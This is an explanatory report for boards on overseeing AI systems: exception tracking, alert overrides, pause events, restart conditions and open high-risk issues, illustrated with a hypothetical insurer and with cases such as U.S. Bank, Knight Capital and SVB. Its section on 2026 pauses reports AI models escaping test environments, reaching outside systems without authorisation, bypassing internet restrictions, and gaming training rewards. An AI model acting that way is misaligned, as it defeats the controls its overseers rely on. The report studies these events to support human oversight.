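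American banks have more than twenty years' experience with exceptions to their rules. If a bank's policy is to lend no more than 80% of a property's value and it lends one customer 90%, that loan is an exception. Under the real-estate lending guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), banks should establish review and approval procedures for such loans and give their boards timely and adequate reports. Regulators also set their own loan-to-value limits, which the Federal Reserve allows a bank to exceed if it keeps supporting documents in the permanent credit file. According to BankersOnline's *Exception to LTV Ratio* (2004), loans above the regulators' limits could not total more than 100% of the bank's capital and surplus.

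The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published more detailed advice to its examiners in July 2026. *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) separates exceptions into loans that broke the rules at approval, loans that later breached a financial condition, and loans with missing or outdated documents. The OCC tells examiners not to criticise a loan solely because it is an exception, since a bank may have good reasons to lend to a creditworthy customer who doesn't fit its policy. But many exceptions that each look harmless can together make the portfolio much riskier.

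The OCC does not treat a low number of exceptions as proof of good lending, because a bank with none may have a policy so broad that almost any loan complies, or one looser than the board would want. The insurer could likewise eliminate its 600 waivers by abolishing the rules that managers keep waiving. When a bank changes its policy because of the number of exceptions, the OCC tells examiners to assess how the change affects risk.

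Banks commonly set limits on exceptions as a percentage of the loan portfolio and of capital, often with separate limits for each type. Some also track exceptions by loan officer or broker, which would show if one person was approving most of them. The OCC also pays attention to unidentified exceptions, which bank staff missed and auditors or examiners found later. A few of these are not a concern, but a large number suggests that the bank's own count is unreliable.

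The most useful of these practices for the insurer is to compare how loans with and without exceptions perform. If the loans with exceptions default no more often, the rule may be stricter than necessary. If they default much more often, managers are waiving a rule that matters. The insurer can have its handlers recheck 200 of the 600 claims with a waiver and compare the error rate with that of similar claims without one. It should also count the waivers that have no end date, because a waiver that lasts for years is effectively a new rule.

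The OCC's advice reflects what supervisors have learned from examining banks, and the handbook gives no figures on how much riskier exception loans are. The advice also concerns waivers by people, so it is of little help in deciding when an AI system should refer a case.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have better data on what happens when software flags a case for human review. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*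 (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which has not yet been peer reviewed, combined studies of drug-interaction warnings and found an average override rate of 79.8%.

Many of the warnings behind these high rates were not worth acting on. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) examined 382 warnings from one hospital's system and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately picked types of warning that doctors often overrode, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole system, but for those types the software was mainly at fault.

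In other cases the doctors were usually wrong to dismiss the warning. Two studies covered outpatient or primary care in the same three years, 2009 to 2011:

| | Drug-interaction warnings | Kidney warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Share overridden | about 60% | 78.2% |
| Overrides that researchers rechecked | 496 | 289 |
| Share of those that were appropriate | 68.2% | 29.4% |

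The first column comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) and the second from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014). As with Team A and Team B, the override rates don't show whether the overrides were right. Most of the rechecked overrides were justified in one study and unjustified in the other. The interaction study drew its sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so typical doctors may have done better or worse than 68.2%.

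The difference between appropriate and inappropriate overrides matters to patients. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues describe, there were 16.5 actual or potential harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. But only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues found had assessed clinical outcomes. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to look at the reasons for overrides and at what happened to patients afterwards.

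The insurer's specialists could start dismissing referrals for the same reason. Of 2,400 referred claims, the system would have been wrong about 720, so specialists would find a mistake in roughly one file in three. With 30,000 referrals, they would find a mistake in one file in eleven. They might well begin to skim, which would raise their error rate above 5%. The insurer should therefore report the share of referrals in which the specialist prevented a mistake, because a very low share suggests the threshold is too cautious.

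### When managers benefit from a lower rate

For example, managers at U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in America, controlled both the threshold and the test of it. Banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the government. U.S. Bank's software raised alerts about unusual transactions for staff to investigate. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, describes how the bank capped the number of alerts based on how many investigators it had rather than on risk. As late as 2012, it had over $340 billion in assets but only 30 investigators.

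The bank had a way to check whether the caps were too low. From 2007, staff investigated samples of transactions that fell just short of producing an alert. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), these tests regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of the sampled transactions, and sometimes as many as 80%. In November 2011, staff put the average for the past year at 50%. Some employees wanted more alerts and more investigators, but the bank instead stopped the tests in April 2012.

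The following year, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that warned about the caps. FinCEN found that the chief compliance officer removed the warnings and added positive information about the programme. In 2018 the bank's parent company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank agreed to pay another $70 million to FinCEN.

The managers at U.S. Bank were saving on staff, but a bonus for reducing exceptions would create the same temptation. Suppose the insurer promises its claims managers a bonus if they halve referrals from 2,400 to 1,200. Improving the model is difficult, but they can lower the threshold in a few minutes. If they do, the system will decide 1,200 more claims itself. Suppose it gets 300 of these wrong, whereas specialists would have got 60 wrong. The managers would earn their bonus and the company would save 600 hours of specialists'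 time, but it would get 240 more claims wrong.

The error rate among cases not referred reveals this, but only if the insurer measures it among the right claims. Across all the claims that the system handles without a specialist, the rate rises only from 3.0% to 3.2%, and an audit of 800 random claims couldn't reliably detect such a small change. If handlers instead check 200 of the 1,200 claims that the old threshold would have referred, they should find about 50 errors. That is a rate of 25%, with a margin of about six percentage points, which is clearly above the usual 3%.

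The insurer should also check claims just above the current threshold every quarter, as U.S. Bank did until 2012, even when nobody reports a change. It can't apply the result to all unreferred claims, because claims nearest the threshold are the most likely to be wrong. When U.S. Bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 extra alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about one report for every eleven alerts. That is far below the 50% in its earlier tests, though a single report may cover several alerts. The insurer therefore needs the random sample to estimate the overall error rate and the threshold sample to judge whether it refers enough claims. Neither sample will help for long if managers whose bonuses depend on the referral rate can cancel the checks without telling the board.

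## What should a board learn from a pause?

Audit samples and threshold checks will eventually show that an AI system has gone wrong, and someone must then decide whether to stop it. A pause event is a stop, restriction or rollback of an AI system because of a fault, a breached limit or a doubt about safety. Routine maintenance doesn't count. Besides how long the system was off, directors need to know how long the fault had been affecting customers and what the company required before it switched the system back on. Managers may tell them only that the system was off for a week and is now running again.

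### Four ways to pause

The hypothetical insurer could pause its claims system in any of these ways:

- Full stop. The system decides nothing, and new claims wait.
- Restriction. The system keeps working on some claims, such as lost phones, but not on others, such as water damage.
- Rollback. The company returns to an earlier version of the system.
- Manual work. People decide the claims without the system.

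A full stop can't last long unless people take over the work, and the insurer doesn't have enough reviewers. It receives about 1,100 claims a day. The system pays about 880 on its own and recommends declining about 220, which is as many as its ten reviewers can read. If people had to decide every claim, and the simpler ones took five minutes each, the insurer would need about 27 reviewers. With ten, it would fall behind by about 4,800 claims a week.

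A restriction is easier to sustain than a full pause. The system could keep paying claims while people decide the other 220 a day without its recommendation. This is safe only if the fault hasn't also affected the payments, so the insurer should check its audit sample of payments before choosing this option.

### Twelve days of a fault

Suppose an update from the vendor makes the system mistake burst pipes for floods. The share of decline recommendations that are wrong rises from 10% to 25%. Fewer invalid claims happen to come in that month, so the system still recommends declining about 220 claims a day, and the daily total doesn't reveal the problem.

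The handlers who audit declines find the problem. They recheck about 31 declines a week, so after nine days they have rechecked 40. They would normally expect about four to be wrong, but they find ten. Chance alone would produce ten or more only about once in 200 times. Three days later the head of claims decides to stop the decline recommendations.

| Step | Day | Who could act | What a long wait before this step suggests |
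|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | 0 | The manager who approved the update | |
| Someone detects it | 9 | The audit handlers | The company checks too few decisions, or checks them too late |
| Decision to stop | 12 | The head of claims | Staff don't know who may decide, or how much evidence they need |
| System stops | 12, two hours later | The engineers | Nobody has practised switching it off |
| Last affected customer receives payment | 33 | The claims handlers | The company can't easily trace the decisions it got wrong |
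| Restart | 40 | The head of claims and the chief risk officer | The repair was difficult, or the first attempt failed its tests |

The pause lasted 28 days, but the harm happened in the 12 days before it. At 220 a day, the insurer has 2,640 decline recommendations to re-examine. That would take the ten reviewers another twelve days of work on top of their new claims, and the company should really give the files to people who didn't confirm the refusals the first time. About 660 of the recommendations were wrong. If reviewers caught half of these at the time, about 330 customers with valid claims still received a refusal. (Around 260 of the 660 would have been wrong without the fault, but the insurer owes those customers money too.)

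Each day earlier that the company stops the system leaves 220 fewer files to reopen, whether it detects the problem sooner or decides sooner. Faster detection costs money because handlers would have to check more files each week, but removing the three days between detection and decision may cost almost nothing. Perhaps the data-science team argued that 40 files were too few to prove anything, and the head of claims was on leave with no deputy. The company could have agreed in advance how many files would be enough and who would decide in the head's absence.

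Managers can also make detection look faster than it was by choosing which date to count from. If a customer complained about a burst pipe on day four and nobody followed up, the insurer received its first warning that day. It should report both that date and the date somebody understood the warning. If nobody can establish when a fault began, the insurer should re-examine decisions back to the last audit sample that looked normal.

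### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had much less time to decide. On 1 August 2012, its software for sending orders to stock exchanges malfunctioned and turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight was using ordinary trading software rather than AI, but like many AI systems, the software made decisions faster than people could check them.

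Knight had installed new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. A counter was supposed to stop the function when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the function kept sending orders.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified the error. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to act. But it had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

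Once the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. They could still see that something was wrong, but they had no procedure for responding to such an incident. The technology team looked for the cause while the software kept trading. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

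One attempted repair made things worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too. A rollback helps only if the earlier version is safe, and a company can't find that out during an emergency.

Most of the insurer's delay came before anyone noticed the fault, while Knight's staff noticed the positions at the market open but could not stop the trading for most of an hour. A board that sees only the total time from fault to stop can't tell whether its company is slow to notice faults or slow to stop them.

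Knight had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data after the market opened, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for limiting its response to changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Directors who hear that the insurer has repaired the burst-pipe fault should therefore ask whether the same vendor's updates could have changed anything else. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, much less than the later fault had already cost it.

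### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, described pauses in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explain what each company did next. OpenAI paused again in September after an AI agent got around its internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic delayed training its latest model in November, though no incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety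 concerns*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

| | What stopped | What continued | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation from the internet and wider monitoring |
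| Anthropic, summer | Tests of unreleased models' hacking skills, and higher-risk training | Lower-risk training | Several weeks for the training; some was still paused on 31 August | Software that blocks escape attempts; manual review of some training tasks |
| OpenAI, September | All training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attacks on its own defences |
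| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Enough progress on safety by January |

These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves, which benefit from looking careful, and the pauses affected model development rather than decisions about customers. But they show how much the word "pause" can leave out. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks by one measure, yet its largest run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted ten days later, and that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and OpenAI's customer products kept running throughout. A director who heard only "we paused for two weeks" could easily have thought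 that more had stopped, and that all of it had restarted.

OpenAI also set a time limit for deciding whether to pause. When its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff can therefore pause an activity without the proof of a problem that the insurer's data-science team in effect demanded.

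Business Standard reports that in the September incident, a month later, OpenAI's training run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they missed the limit by about two hours. An automatic stop that fails can be worse than none, because people may wait for it to work.

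Anthropic also had trouble acting on problems it had detected. Earlier in the year, its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A report on detection times alone would have looked good because the monitors had flagged the tasks.

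The same post describes a successful rollback. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. Unlike Knight, it had a saved version from before the fault appeared, so it went back to that version and discarded three days of training. It also changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the behaviour again.

### What to require before a restart

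After that rollback, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated each one only after repairing it and confirming that it passed a rebuilt review. The review requirement is easy to check because a task has either passed or not.

Some of the other conditions are looser. WPXI reports that Anthropic would extend its November delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but an outsider can't tell how much progress would satisfy it. In September, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run further attacks on its own defences. A company could meet the second requirement by running the attacks, whatever they found.

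In its tests, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it repaired these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If it had closed only the gap from September, as Knight might have done, it would have resumed with the other flaws in place.

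Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed all of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

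The insurer can base its restart conditions on results. It has the 2,640 re-examined cases, so it can run the repaired system on them and compare the answers. But the engineers will probably have used them to find the fault, so the system should also have to pass a test on files they haven't seen. If it makes 400 new decline recommendations and handlers find that 40 are wrong, the error rate is back to about 10%, give or take three percentage points. The insurer could then restart with a tenth of the claims and check more of them than usual for the first few weeks.

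The head of claims is under pressure to clear the backlog, so the chief risk officer should sign off the restart with them. If the two agree to restart before every repair is finished, the remaining repairs belong on the board's list of open issues.

### Why a count of pauses is ambiguous

Suppose the insurer states in its annual report that it never paused its AI system. The system may have worked well all year. Or nobody may have been looking for faults, or staff may have seen one and been afraid to stop a system that saves the company money. A high count is no easier to interpret, because five pauses could come from a poor system, good monitoring or an alarm that goes off too easily.

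The count also depends on what a company calls a pause. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither that decision nor Anthropic's November delay stopped anything that was already running. A company can count such decisions to look careful, or describe a real stop as maintenance to look reliable.

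Near misses help directors judge whether a year without pauses means that none were needed or that faults went unnoticed. A near miss is a fault that could have harmed someone but didn't, either because staff caught it in time or by luck. If the insurer's engineers found eleven faults while testing updates last year and stopped each one before it reached customers, it is more believable that no pause was needed. If they recorded none, the directors should doubt the records, since software that changes regularly will almost certainly produce some faults. The company can also test its monitoring by putting a known fault into a copy of the system and timing how long staff take to notice.

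The board should also see pause requests that managers refused. For each one, the insurer can record who asked, who refused and why, and what a later check of the affected claims found. There will probably be too few for percentages to mean much, so directors should read them individually. A refusal may have been right, but if handlers asked for a pause on day four of the burst-pipe fault and a manager told them to wait for more data, that decision accounts for eight of the twelve days, or 1,760 claims.

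A report of no pause requests is also ambiguous, because staff may have had concerns they didn't raise. At U.S. Bank, employees who wanted more alerts and investigators did not get them, and the bank then stopped the tests that supported their case. Staff who see that happen are unlikely to ask again. The insurer can let its staff request a pause without going through the manager whose targets would suffer. It should also judge requests by what staff knew at the time, because someone blamed for a false alarm will hesitate to raise a real one.

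Some pauses apply to every new model, so nobody has to persuade a manager to hold back a particular one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The insurer could similarly run each update alongside the current version for two weeks before it affects any claims.

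Rehearsing a pause gives the board evidence even in a year with no faults. The insurer could choose a quiet day, switch the system off without warning the engineers, and measure how long the stop takes. It would also learn whether the previous version still runs and how many claims the reviewers can decide on their own. If they finish only 400 of the day's 1,100 claims, the company can't sustain a full stop, even if its emergency plan calls for one. Reviewers who never decide claims without the system lose practice, so the first rehearsal may go worse than managers expect.

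### What stopping costs

A pause can harm the people who depend on the service. While the insurer's system is off, a family with a ruined kitchen waits longer for its payout. A bank that switches off its fraud software lets more fraud through, and a hospital that stops using a system to prioritise patients may be slower to find the urgent ones.

During the burst-pipe fault, the system makes about 33 more wrong decline recommendations a day than usual. If reviewers catch half of them, the insurer wrongly refuses about 17 more customers a day. Stopping the whole system would spare those 17 but hold up around 860 valid payments a day, so a full stop is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more harm than about 50 delayed payments. A full stop may well be worthwhile if the delay is a day or two, but it probably isn't after a month of growing backlog. Stopping only the decline recommendations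 spares the same 17 customers without delaying the payments, so the insurer needs to be able to restrict the system as well as switch it off.

The AI developers also bore costs. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. WPXI reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day he announced the November delay. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, although one day's price can't isolate its effect, especially since the announcement covered much else.

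Competition makes pausing harder to justify. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, and argued against one developer pausing alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay in November shows that a company may still choose to pause without such a promise, although UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the lost time. The argument against pausing alone is weaker for the insurer. If it stops a faulty claims system for a month, a competitor that keeps its own system running doesn't make the insurer's customers less safe.

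A more practical objection is that if pausing is too easy, companies will stop systems that are working properly. OpenAI warns its own customers that safety checks on its Astra model may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack. The insurer can estimate how often this would happen. Suppose it treats a certain number of wrong files among each 40 audited declines as an alarm:

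| Wrong files that raise the alarm | Chance of catching the burst-pipe fault within nine days | False alarms when nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 56% | About one in five years |
| 7 or more | 90% | About four a year |

With the stricter limit, the insurer was slightly lucky to catch the fault on day nine. With the looser limit, it would probably have caught the fault by then, but if every alarm led to a full stop, customers would also face four unnecessary shutdowns a year. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm, as doctors ignore drug warnings that are usually irrelevant.

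The insurer can avoid most of this by responding to an alarm in stages. If seven files are wrong, the handlers could be required to check another 100 declines that day. They should find about 10 wrong if the system is working normally, and about 25 if it has the burst-pipe fault. Four false alarms a year would then require 400 extra file checks and no shutdowns. Only a bad result in the larger sample would stop the decline recommendations, and the head of claims or a named deputy would have to act on it the same day. A board could keep the power to order a pause, but directors who meet every quarter can't make that decision within hours.

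OpenAI's rule is to pause unless staff can rule out a fault within 30 minutes. That suits a training run, because a delay costs the company money but leaves no customer waiting. It would also have suited Knight, which was losing $10 million a minute. The insurer's customers lose something whether the system keeps running or stops, so the insurer could reasonably take a day to check 100 files before deciding, but it had no comparable reason to take three days.

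## How should high-risk issues that stay open be reported?

A company that restarts an AI system before finishing every repair is running a system with known faults, and it probably has other faults that never led to a pause. An unresolved high-risk issue is a known weakness, rated high-risk, that the company has not finished repairing or whose repair nobody independent has verified. If managers report only the number of open issues, it can stay at twelve all year because they repair nothing or because new issues replace the ones they repair.

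### Open, repaired, verified, closed

The hypothetical insurer's audit suggested that 27.5% of decline recommendations were wrong for customers who had claimed in a second language, compared with 8% for everyone else. Suppose a larger sample confirms both rates. The issue would then go through four stages:

| Stage | What it means | In this case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The company knows of the weakness and rates it high-risk | The larger sample confirms the gap | The chief risk officer |
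| Repaired | The owner considers the work finished | The vendor delivers a retrained model | The head of claims |
| Verified | People who don't report to the owner have tested the repair | Handlers recheck 400 new declines from this group and find 34 wrong (8.5%) | Internal audit |
| Closed | The issue comes off the list, with the test result on record | The error rate now matches that of other customers | The chief risk officer |

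Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for the agency's bank examiners, a formal finding closes only after examiners have checked that the bank made the repair and that the repair works. Managers are tempted to count an issue as closed once they have repaired it. According to ABA Banking Journal (2017), the agency once labelled breaches of law "pending validation" when examiners needed more time to check the repair. That label would fit the weaknesses that OpenAI said it had repaired but that METR and Redwood Research had not verified.

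The head of claims can propose a rating but shouldn't set it, because a high rating may force them to spend money. The chief risk officer should lower a rating only on new evidence, and should tell the board when they do. If the insurer stopped using the system to recommend declines for these customers, those customers would no longer be exposed to its errors and a lower rating would be fair. Good progress on the retrained model would not justify a lower rating. A rating can also rise the longer an issue stays open. The Federal Reserve separates findings that need attention from those that need immediate attention, and its examiners can move a finding to the more urgent group if the bank is too slow.

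### What directors need to know about each issue

By 30 September, the insurer's entry for this issue might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision affected | Refusing claims made in a second language |
| People exposed | 2,000 customers a quarter; the system wrongly recommends declining 550 of their claims, and about 275 still get a refusal if reviewers catch half |
| Age | Opened 15 January, eight and a half months ago |
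| Due date | Originally 31 March, now 31 December |
| Extensions | Three |
| Interim protection | A second reviewer reads each refusal; nobody has measured how many errors this catches |
| Owner | The head of claims, by name |
| Choice now required | Pay three specialists to decide these claims, switch off the recommendations for this group, or accept the risk until 31 December |

The entry lets directors estimate how a delay will affect customers. Three extensions of three months each mean about 825 more customers with valid claims will be refused, or fewer if the second reviewer is catching some of the errors. Directors could not work this out if a manager told them only that "delivery has moved to the fourth quarter".

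Boards need separate evidence that interim protections work, because a weak measure can make a long delay look harmless. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of a failed bank, gives three examples of interim measures: limiting the risks a bank may take, sending its board more reports and hiring outsiders to conduct a review. Only a measure like the first would directly protect the insurer's customers.

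The owner of an open issue has to be a person rather than a committee. The OCC requires its examiners to record who is responsible for each repair and when it is due. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said committees in her organisation had become "a source for plausible deniability". But naming the head of claims as owner will achieve little if they can't pay the vendor or switch off the recommendations.

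### Twelve issues, or the same twelve?

Suppose the insurer reports twelve open high-risk issues at the end of each of four quarters. It could have opened and closed twelve every quarter, or left the same twelve open since January:

| | Constant turnover | No movement |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the end of each quarter | 12 | 12 |
| Inflow over the year (new or reopened) | 48 | 0 |
| Closed over the year | 48 | 0 |
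| Age of the oldest at year end | Under three months | Twelve months |
| Past the original due date | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Closed issues that later reopened | 12 of 48 (25%) | None closed |

The second company is clearly stuck, and since it recorded no new issues, it may also have stopped looking for them. But the first isn't necessarily doing well. It keeps finding serious weaknesses, perhaps because it puts systems into use too early, and a quarter of its repairs didn't last.

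Extending deadlines can distort the share of issues reported as overdue. If managers at the second company had extended the deadlines for eight of the nine late issues, only one of the twelve (8%) would be past its current due date. The board therefore needs the share measured against the original due dates.

The average time to close an issue can mislead too, because it leaves out everything still open. A company that closes ten easy issues after 30 days each and leaves two hard ones open for 400 days reports an average of 30 days. When it closes the hard ones, the average over all twelve rises to 92 days. Managers would look worse for doing the work that mattered most, so directors should see the ages of the issues that are still open.

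### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, failed in March 2023, the day after customers withdrew over $40 billion. It had 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review.

The Federal Reserve also published the date it opened each finding, which shows how old each one was when SVB failed. Fifteen of the 31 were more than a year old, including seven that were more than two years old, and the oldest had been open for three years and nine months. The other 16 all dated from the bank's final year, so SVB was leaving old issues open while new ones arrived quickly. Twelve of the 31 required immediate attention, yet five of those were over a year old.

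In May 2022, supervisors told SVB's board in a letter that it had not held senior managers accountable for fixing problems (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, 2023). They added that reports to the audit committee lacked a thorough analysis of outstanding issues and plans for the overdue ones, and that the committee had not made clear what it needed. SVB's response included hiring risk officers with experience of large banks, although it had no chief risk officer from April to December. But the Federal Reserve concluded that the board often treated findings as a "compliance exercise" rather than as risks to manage.

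One finding, from November 2021, concerned SVB's plan for raising cash in an emergency. Sixteen months later, the bank had only partly addressed the finding. It had not tested borrowing from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility in 2022, and when the run came, it could not move its collateral there quickly. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved SVB but could have made its failure more orderly.

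SVB also made a problem look smaller without reducing it. It had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers changed their model to assume that customers would keep deposits at the bank for longer. The reported risk fell, but the bank held the same assets and owed the same deposits. The board's risk committee had received reports of the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew.

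People still disagree about what the findings covered. Bowman said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings SVB had received since 2019 addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) much the same. Yet the published list includes six findings on liquidity (the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back) and one on interest-rate risk. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as addressing a risk, because supervisors criticised how SVB managed its liquidity but considered the amount it held sufficient.

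Bowman has drawn on a new review by an outside firm, which the Federal Reserve hired in early 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). A letter to her published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) alleges that the firm has a significant conflict of interest. Whoever is right, seven of the 31 open findings concerned the risks that brought the bank down. The other 24 were about subjects such as data protection and control of access to computer systems, so a director who saw only the total could not have told how many concerned those risks.

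Serious issues are also easy to postpone while nothing has gone wrong. Rosengren and Comati (2026) argue that Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses were long-standing, and that American bank supervision encourages firm action once losses appear rather than when a bank first takes the risk. A company would make the same mistake if it ranked its open issues by the losses they had caused so far.

### Accepting a risk, again and again

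A company can't repair everything at once, and some repairs aren't worth making. If the insurer is about to replace its claims system, for example, retraining the old model may be a waste of money. In such cases the company can use a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to live with a known risk until a stated date.

The person who accepts a high-risk issue staying open should be senior to the issue's owner and shouldn't gain from the delay. The insurer might let its chief risk officer accept such an issue once, for up to 90 days. The board's risk committee would have to decide on anything longer or outside the board's risk appetite. An unlawful practice remains unlawful no matter who at the company accepts it.

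The decision also needs reasons. SVB's supervisors complained that its risk reports did not properly explain why the bank should or shouldn't accept a particular risk. For the second-language claims, the reasons to accept the risk might be that the retrained model arrives in December and three specialists are hard to hire for one quarter. The reason not to accept it is that about 275 people would be wrongly refused in the meantime.

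After seven 90-day renewals, the insurer will have accepted the risk for about two years and wrongly refused some 2,200 customers, though each renewal may seem reasonable because it is short and the repair seems nearly ready. The insurer will in effect have a policy, which the board never chose, of giving worse service to people who claim in a second language. Every renewal request should therefore show the total time and estimated harm since the first acceptance, and the second renewal should go to the full board. The issue should also stay on the open list while the risk is accepted, because it hasn't been repaired.

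### What happens when managers have a closure target

Suppose the board offers managers a bonus for cutting open issues from twelve to six within a year. Two new issues arise, so managers have to get eight off the list:

| How they leave the list | Issues | Has the weakness gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent staff verify the repair | 1 | Yes |
| Managers close them before anyone tests the repair | 2 | Nobody knows |
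| Managers downgrade them to medium without new evidence | 2 | No |
| Managers split one into four parts, each rated medium | 1 | No |
| Managers move them to a separate list of accepted risks | 2 | No |

The managers reach the target even though only one repair has been shown to work. The board could see this if the report included the reason each issue left the list.

Splitting an issue can also make a repair look nearly finished. The head of claims could break the second-language issue into ten tasks and complete nine, including rewriting the training notes and updating the help page. Reported progress would be 90%, but if the tenth task was to retrain the model, it would still make as many errors as before. The insurer should keep the tasks under the original issue, with its original rating and date, until the error rate has fallen.

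Internal audit can detect early closing by retesting a random selection of closed issues. A sample of ten is too small to estimate the overall rate, but if three still have the fault, directors have good reason to stop trusting the closure figures. Staff may also stop reporting weaknesses because each new one threatens a bonus, which is harder to detect. A sudden fall in newly reported issues is a warning sign, especially if the audit samples contain as many errors as before.

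Leaving risk out of managers' pay isn't a good answer either. SVB tied its executives' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, which gave them little reason to spend money on repairs. The insurer could instead tie pay to a result that managers can't produce by relabelling, such as an independently measured fall in wrong declines among second-language customers.

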